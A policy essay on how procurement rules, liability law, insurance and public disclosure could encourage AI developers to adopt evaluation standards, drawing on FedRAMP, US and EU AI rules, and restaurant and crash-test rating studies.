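The US government set up FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services, in 2011 so that agencies would not repeat one another's checks. An accredited outside assessor checks a service against a common list of security controls. One agency can then approve the service, and others can reuse the evidence when they decide whether to buy it.

Agencies could save a lot of money by sharing assessments. If 30 agencies each spent $200,000 assessing the same service, they would spend $6 million. One shared assessment costing $1 million, plus $20,000 for each agency to read it, would cost $1.6 million. In 2022 Congress further encouraged reuse by telling agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate.

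In practice, approval often took a year or more and cost suppliers between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars. For most of the programme's history, a supplier also usually needed an agency to sponsor it. The sponsor did much of the work while every later buyer benefited, so each agency had a reason to free-ride by waiting for another to go first.

Agencies didn't always use the programme when they were supposed to. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that approvals had grown from 390 to 926 in two years. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed said they sometimes used cloud services that lacked FedRAMP approval, and one was using 90 of them. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster process that relies more on automated checks and doesn't need a sponsor.

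A programme like FedRAMP could work for AI evaluation, but it would need to keep up with more frequent changes to the product. FedRAMP itself assesses how securely a chatbot's servers hold an agency's data, but doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives citizens wrong advice.

### What suppliers write on the form

Many American cities and counties buy AI without anything like FedRAMP to rely on. Some use a factsheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. The factsheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers on topics such as training data, testing and intended use, and the coalition keeps a registry of the answers. Suppliers must complete it to join the coalition.

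For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed factsheets and interviewed ten public officials and nine people from suppliers. Suppliers usually explained well what their product was for. But 21 of the 39 factsheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the reported tests used a publicly available dataset. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't compare with anything. No supplier earned the top mark for describing its tests.

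The forms read like marketing partly because suppliers use them for marketing. The public registry works as a catalogue, and a factsheet may be the first thing a potential customer sees. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its factsheet. In answer to the question about performance, another reported a 70 to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

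Suppliers also had reasons to leave details out. Public-records laws could let competitors obtain their answers, and several considered their methods their main advantage. Others had built their product on a model from a company such as OpenAI and didn't know how that company had trained it.

Suppliers mostly wanted exposure and a chance to stand out from competitors, and most supported more rigorous evaluation to help them do that. Some asked for ready-made answers about widely used models, so that they wouldn't each have to describe the same model. The interviewers brought up badges, preferred listings and faster contracts as possible rewards, but Kuehnert and colleagues don't report which reward suppliers preferred. Their sample came from organisations already involved with the coalition, so other suppliers may be even less forthcoming.

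Kuehnert and colleagues think the factsheet works best as the start of a conversation, and advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on it alone. That seems right, but narrower questions would also help. Suppliers would find it harder to answer with slogans if they had to state the test set, the harness, the number of attempts and the score. They could show sensitive details to an outside assessor instead of publishing them.

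### What federal buyers ask for

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, issued two memoranda on AI. DOE (2026), a Department of Energy letter on purchasing, explains that they replaced the previous administration's memoranda on buying AI. The memorandum on using AI requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect access to public services, before deploying them, but lets each agency choose the test.

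A third memorandum followed in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies have to request at least four things from a supplier:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores
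- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask for bias test methods and results, or for benchmark scores on qualities such as honesty and accuracy. But agencies should avoid requiring suppliers to share sensitive technical data such as model weights, as Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) points out.

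The memorandum doesn't name an evaluation standard, so two suppliers could both comply by sending scores that can't be compared. But agencies may use the information suppliers send to score bids if the tender says so. An agency could already give points for reports that follow the Network's guidance or STREAM's checklist. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, has gone further by giving itself the right to test language models. Under a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, the government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Suppliers have seven days to report a change that substantially weakens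 a model's safeguards or makes its answers more biased or less accurate, and officials could use these reports to decide when to test the model again.

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses AI internally. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking, so the terms could change.

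As Will describes it, the clause lets the government choose the tests without tying them to a published standard. An earlier draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it penalised a supplier for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, but if the method is secret too, federal testing won't spread an AI standard the way municipal building rules spread LEED. GSA's agreement with CAISI to support evaluation during purchasing could lead to a published method that others could use.

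The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI also don't oblige bidders to follow a particular evaluation standard, and neither does the factsheet that California has asked bidders to complete about any generative AI they offer. An expert group updated the EU clauses in March 2025, and the version for high-risk systems includes an annex in which the buyer and supplier write down how they will measure accuracy. Governments have so far mostly used their purchasing power to get information, and suppliers still decide the form of much of it.

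### Buyers without experts, sellers without buyers

A small city may have nobody who can interpret a test report. Officials and suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies can lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Many agencies look instead for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, from which they learn little about the model itself. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that suppliers have filled in the form. Pooling money would help, because fifty cities that each paid $10,000 could hire a few specialists to assess the products most of them want to buy.

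Purchasing rules also put no pressure on a developer that doesn't want public contracts, such as one that sells only to consumers. Other developers release their models for anyone to download, so an agency can use one without signing a contract with its developer. OMB doesn't apply its memorandum's requirements to models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, though it asks agencies to check them before use.

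Small suppliers may want the contract but be unable to afford the assessment. A $500,000 assessment adds 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million contract but 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. A contractors' association, commenting on GSA's draft clause, asked for gradual introduction and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens (PSC, 2026). GSA launched OneGov, a programme for negotiating discounts directly with software makers, in April 2025, but signed the first direct contract under it with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026). A government could keep small firms in the market by asking for less evidence on low-risk purchases, or by paying for a supplier's first assessment.

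In poorer countries, a foreign funder may have more influence over an AI system than the ministry that uses it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, which no major funder currently does.

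An audit by their organisation, Eticas, shows why such a condition should include publication. The audit found that a national system, which scored 3.9 million children for risk, worked largely as a detector of poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and nobody has released it. Eticas carries out audits, so it would benefit from a rule that required more of them, but funders could choose other auditors.

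### When the government wants something else

A government can also use its purchasing power for purposes that have little to do with good testing. OMB's neutrality rule is partly about accuracy, but it also carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected seriously to GSA's draft clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA then removed most of that wording. In October, however, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying the truth-seeking and neutrality directives (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). Testers can check a model's facts against a reliable source, but people with different politics may disagree about which answers are neutral. If officials change the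 definition of neutrality after an election, suppliers may have to retrain and retest a model that is as accurate as before.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a more serious concern. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label is normally associated with foreign threats and can shut a supplier out of defence work.

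Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the September ruling still stood.

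The dispute was about who controls a model and how the military may use it, not about a poor test result. A supplier could therefore follow an evaluation standard perfectly and still lose its government business, which makes investing in a standard less attractive. If compliance costs $2 million and a contract would bring in $5 million before that cost, compliance pays only if the supplier has more than a 40% chance of winning and keeping the contract.

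Government purchasing could also weaken safety. A developer that sees a competitor lose contracts over usage restrictions may remove its own, even while it improves its test reports. Buyers could reduce this risk by publishing their evaluation requirements separately from their terms of use and by saying which test failures can end a contract. Suppliers would then at least know that a disagreement over weapons or surveillance wouldn't change their evaluation results.

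## Can law and insurance reward adoption without requiring it?

A developer that sells nothing to governments can ignore their purchasing rules, but it still has to worry about lawsuits and fines. Lawmakers can reward companies that follow a voluntary standard by putting them in a better legal position if something goes wrong. Insurers can reward them with lower premiums.

### Four kinds of legal reward

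| Reward, from weakest to strongest | Example | What the company gains | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for disclosure | California's SB 53 | A public record that customers can compare with its rivals' | How it uses standards, and that it does what it says |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Negligence lawsuits | A better chance of winning | That it followed the standard, and that the standard was good enough |
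| Safe harbour | Texas's AI law | Protection from a particular kind of claim | That it meets the conditions in the law |
| Presumption of conformity | EU harmonised standards | The regulator starts by assuming that it complies | That it meets the whole of the relevant standard |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company uses national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The company must also follow its framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

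California's law doesn't say which standards to use, so a company can comply while revealing very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which published a minimal framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide. This matters beyond California because, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that frontier AI rules should centre on published safety frameworks.

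In a negligence lawsuit, the court usually has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Following a respected standard helps to show that it did, but doesn't prove it. In the classic American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs did, yet in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that followed a weak standard could lose for the same reason. It would also have to produce its test records, which might help the plaintiff.

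A safe harbour is more predictable. It protects a company from some liability if the company follows a named standard. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, forbids building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or intentionally discriminating. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it discovers one through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative-AI version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework.

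This safe harbour is narrow. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, so the defence doesn't stop an injured person from suing under another law. The penalty for a violation that a company can't fix is $80,000 to $200,000, which would be a small sum for a frontier developer. The NIST framework, like ISO/IEC 42001, is mostly about orderly management. It calls for organisations to measure their risks but lets them choose the tests.

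The strongest reward is a legal presumption of compliance, which the EU has used since the 1980s for products such as toys and machinery. A law sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed "harmonised" standards. If a toy meets the relevant standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirement, though they can still act if the toy turns out to be dangerous. The maker may choose a different design, but then it has to prove that the toy is safe. Most makers find it cheaper to follow the standard, so it is close to compulsory in practice even though the law doesn't require it.

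The AI Act offers the same presumption, but it has no effect until the standard exists. The standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, are late, and the EU has postponed the rules as well. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

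### Europe's code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU filled the gap with a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from about 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It calls for developers to test for risks such as help with biological weapons, and to elicit a model's abilities as skilfully as a realistic attacker could, but it doesn't set the tasks, harness or pass mark.

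The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

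A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard is available, although signing doesn't give it a presumption of conformity. The Commission then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the code, and has to take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other means, and the Commission has suggested that it compare its own measures with the code's. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have to make that comparison.

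Signatories still have to work out what some of the code means. One commitment requires them to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines only that commitment, using ordinary methods of legal interpretation, and turns it into a detailed checklist. A checklist makes it easier for an outsider to tell a real commitment from a nominal one, though this checklist covers how the company is organised and not its tests.

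The code had little force behind it for a year, until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Just before the deadline, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

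The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, takes the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing.

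In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Critics think enforcement of the EU AI Act is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), from October, describes complaints about its pace and resources. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In November, supporters of an open letter, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on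 what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The letter identifies the main weakness of the European approach so far. The threat of a fine gives companies a good reason to sign and document what they do, but less reason to test well if nobody repeats a sample of the tests.

### From reward to requirement

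American states are moving towards compulsory audits, but they lack an agreed standard. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the NIST framework as the only generally recognised one for AI risk, and says state lawmakers are using it as a baseline. All three federal proposals under consideration in early December 2026, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up a system of evaluations and could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

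| Law or proposal | Which standard it relies on | Who writes the standard | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Nobody in particular | An auditor that the developer pays, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Standards still to come | Working groups convened by a state agency | Auditors on a state register |
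| Virginia HB 797 (law) | None yet | A legislative commission will recommend how to license auditors | Nobody yet |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | No binding federal safety standard; a federal evaluation system | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The conditions for approval before release | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations, with the government approving each release |
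| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Binding federal safety standards | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Illinois has gone furthest in law, but its law is worded as if AI auditors had generally accepted standards, as accountants do. So far they have only a few drafts and proposals. Bullock thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed, but notes that the law gives no state agency explicit power to fill in the details. Because developers pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble.

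The federal proposals have changed quickly. The first, a draft called the Great American AI Act, appeared in June. It would have had CAISI write voluntary guidelines for evaluation and security, while placing some compulsory duties on large developers (McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July a revised version became the FRONTIER Act, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

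Bullock wants a federal law mainly because the June draft would have let the Commerce Department make detailed rules. The department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, licensed auditors and decided what an audit had to include. But Bullock also notes that under the draft, CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor, while a developer that hired one and ignored the findings might face no consequences. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the draft's penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $90 million for a violation lasting 90 days, compared with totals of $1 million to $3 million under the state laws.

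Supporters of private verification argue that it can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition would help only if the verifiers were accountable in this way. If they lost nothing when a model they had approved caused harm, developers would shop for the most lenient verifier, much as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts.

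The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government evaluators. Its sponsors present it as a response to self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the Act's approach depends on how many good evaluators the government can hire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar plan for testing before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. But it also notes that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing.

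### Adopting before the law arrives

The prospect of these laws gives a developer some reason to adopt a standard now. Suppose preparing for audits under a particular standard costs $4 million if the developer starts today and $10 million if it has to rush after a law passes. Starting today is cheaper on average if there is more than a 40% chance that a law will use that standard.

Uncertainty about which standard the law will require can cancel this incentive. If an audit law is 60% likely but could require any one of three equally likely standards, each has only a 20% chance of becoming compulsory. The company will put off work that is useful under only one standard, even though it thinks a law is probably coming. It would still do work that is useful under all three. For example, if keeping complete test logs costs $1 million now and would save $2.5 million under any of the laws, the expected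 saving is $1.5 million, which is more than the cost. Lawmakers could therefore speed up adoption by agreeing early on what developers must record, even while they argue about who should do the audits.

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the threat of regulation can change companies' behaviour. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) used membership of conservation groups in each American state as a rough measure of that threat. Companies cut their toxic releases more in states with higher membership. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the threat from that of other local pressures, such as customers who care about pollution.

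In the same paper's model, companies restrain themselves partly to make new laws less likely. This can leave everyone better off, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. But a developer may adopt just enough of a standard to persuade legislators not to pass a law. If the threat of a law then fades, the developer has less reason to keep following the standard. Delaying when a law takes effect also weakens the incentive. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Several generations of models could come out in that time.

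### How insurance would reward testing

Insurers have promoted product standards before. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago helped fund the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. An insurer can encourage companies to adopt an AI evaluation standard by charging less to those that follow it, or by refusing to cover those that don't.

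Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customers' money and has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, and that testing the agent as a standard requires would halve that chance. The average loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 a year. If the insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, the annual premium would fall from $300,000 to $150,000. The testing would be worth paying for at $100,000 a year, but not at $200,000 unless it also brought in customers or prevented losses that the policy doesn't cover.

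An insurer could instead offer no discount but exclude AI claims from untested companies. A tested company would pay $250,000 a year for the tests and the premium together. An untested one would pay for neither but lose an average of $200,000 a year, so going without is slightly cheaper on average. Most companies that couldn't survive a $10 million loss would still rather pay. But a start-up with only $1 million to lose would lose an average of just $20,000 a year, because it would go bankrupt and leave its victims with the rest of the loss. The companies with the least to lose will therefore go without both insurance and tests, unless the law or their customers require cover.

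Companies have begun using both methods. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system to gauge the risk. AIUC links its cover for AI agents to the AIUC-1 certificate, and in February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced such a policy.

Other insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A blanket exclusion doesn't reward companies for adopting an evaluation standard, because it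 removes cover even from those that test carefully.

Frontier developers have particular trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion.

### Why the largest losses are hard to price

Insurance works best when losses are frequent and independent. If 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could cause losses at all of them at once. The insurer might then pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which is the same average, but few insurers could survive the $10 billion year.

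Nobody knows the average risk of a catastrophe. Suppose six developers each operate for five years without a disaster. That record is compatible with an annual chance of nearly 10% for each developer, and also with one in a million. For a $50 billion loss, a fair premium before the insurer's costs would be $500 million a year if the annual chance were 1%, but only $5 million if it were 0.01%. An insurer that can't tell these chances apart can't work out how much to discount the premium for good testing.

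Better evaluations would help only to a limited extent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, or to predict how people will use a system. Insurers have far more claims to learn from in computer security than in AI, yet a 2021 study from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security practices less than policymakers might have hoped.

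The nuclear industry handles its largest losses by sharing them. Each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to about $16 billion in total, and a federal law limits their liability beyond that point. Each operator therefore has money at stake in the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Six companies would have to find almost $2.7 billion each to match the nuclear total. The legal limit also has a drawback, since operators don't pay for damage above it.

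### When a safe harbour protects the careless

Legal protection can make companies less careful. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and thorough testing for $3 million would cut the chance to 1%. If the developer has to compensate its victims, it expects to lose $5 million without the tests and $4 million with them, including the cost of testing, so it tests. Now suppose the law protects any company from liability if it follows a weak standard, which costs $500,000 and doesn't reduce the risk. The developer will follow the weak standard and skip the thorough tests, which saves it $3.5 million. The expected harm to victims is then $5 million, and they can't recover any of it.

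This is a serious objection to giving AI developers broad protection now, when existing standards leave out so much. The Institute for Security and Technology favours liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, because liability would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It adds that somebody still has to turn this one-sentence principle into a workable rule. The SAFE AI Act would go in this direction by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

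A narrower safe harbour would do less harm. Connecticut's 2021 data breach law spares companies punitive damages if they follow a recognised security framework, but they still have to compensate their victims. In the example above, a developer with that protection would still have a reason to do the thorough tests.

An expiry date on legal protection can stop companies from relying on an outdated standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a defence against some data-breach lawsuits to companies that follow a recognised security framework, and they have a year to catch up when the framework changes. A year may be too long for AI models, so the protection could instead apply to one version of a model and end when the developer changes it substantially.

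Government approval of the standard would keep companies from choosing the easiest one, but only if the government reviews it closely. The US Supreme Court has distinguished between quick and thorough reviews of medical devices. In 1996 it let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a quick federal review, a type that took an average of 20 hours. In 2008 it blocked similar claims over a device that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. An AI law could likewise offer little protection for a certificate based on paperwork and more for one based on months of testing with full access.

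A company should lose its protection if it hides a bad result or tests a different version from the one it sells. But a company that fears a bad result may choose not to test. American aviation has a rule that partly addresses this problem. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no crime or accident. Texas's defence for companies that discover their own violations works similarly. Applied to AI evaluation, this approach would protect a developer that finds a fault, reports it promptly and fixes it, but a developer that never ran the test would have to defend itself in court without that protection.

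## Does the public notice or use evaluation results?

Most people who use a chatbot will never read a test report, but they can still influence developers. They can do so directly, by choosing a product because of its results, or indirectly, through journalists, campaigners, investors and voters who use published results to press companies. For example, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments over a late Gemini safety report, and they could do this whether or not Gemini's users had noticed the delay. Both routes depend on published results, so a secret review such as the August testing framework gives the public very little to use.

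### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, though each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule. From January 1998, inspectors gave out cards with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants with lower scores got a card showing their score. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result from the pavement.

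Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections of 13,544 restaurants with their tax records. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's sales didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. After restaurants had to display their grades, sales rose by 5.7% at those with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one) and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

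The last finding became the best-known argument for public grades, but it has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the grade cards arrived, and that hospital admissions there were already falling by then. The same analysis produced nearly the same apparent effect in southern counties that hadn't changed their grading.

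In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The decline had begun in 1994, and the supposed benefit appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants hadn't yet received a card.

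Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on sales and inspection scores. However, Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that inspectors had become more generous. Without that data, there is still good evidence that customers used the grades, but much less evidence that kitchens became cleaner. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but either cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors could explain the increase.

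Customers also respond to where and how they see a grade. San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores were already public when they were added to Yelp, a review site people use to decide where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that adding them reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. A warning message shown only for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%.

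### Crash tests that carmakers didn't ask for

No law required carmakers to earn a good rating from Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme that published its first results in 1997. Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star out of four, and the car was off the market within months, according to the British motoring organisation The AA. The Rover's design dated from 1980, so the rating may only have hastened its end. Carmakers complained that four stars were impossible. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that the Volvo S40 earned them five months later. The S40's Euro NCAP result sheet (1997) shows that it was the only one of 13 family cars to do so. Volvo could hardly have redesigned a car in five months, but its result made the complaint hard to believe.

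The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization funded by insurers, has rated cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor since 1995. In May 2013 it announced small sport utility vehicles' results in a new crash test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Television coverage reached an estimated 63 million viewers. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, surveyed dealers and found that sales of the top-rated Subaru Forester were 14% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before.

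The test probably explains only part of that increase. Those dealers' sales of other Subaru models also rose by about 9%, and the second week ended in a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot barely changed, from 426 to 419. Only 38% of the Jeep dealers' representatives had heard of its rating.

Even so, thirteen carmakers had redesigned models to do better on the test within about two years of its introduction in 2012, according to Brethwaite, Zuby and Nolan (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*. They presumably cared about their reputation and advertising over the life of a model, as well as one week's sales. Some strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side the test hit, so IIHS added a passenger-side version (IIHS, 2025).

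Better crash ratings go with fewer deaths. Drivers of cars rated good in the corner test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that the whole programme saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared actual deaths with the number expected if the share of cars rated good had never risen. They tried to exclude improvements from airbags and other required equipment, but their method still credits the ratings with nearly all the remaining progress. They also work for the institute that runs the tests, so the figure is best treated as generous.

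Restaurant hygiene cards and crash ratings both reduced a long technical report to a few grades that anyone could rank, and people could compare the grades before they paid. The tested companies also couldn't prevent the tests, because health inspectors arrive unannounced and a crash-test programme can buy a car from a dealer.

From 2011, restaurant managers in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to say before each inspection whether they wanted a letter grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade. Of those who declined, 49% would have received an A, and the cleanest A restaurants were less likely to take part than weaker A restaurants. The cleanest may have felt that their reputation was good enough without a grade. Customers could therefore infer little from a missing grade, and the same would be true of a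 missing label on an AI product if labels were voluntary.

Voluntary display did better in Los Angeles. In cities that hadn't yet made display compulsory, restaurants' scores rose by 3.9%, not far below the 5.3% rise where it was compulsory. But restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a mandate.

### What labels do to people's trust in AI

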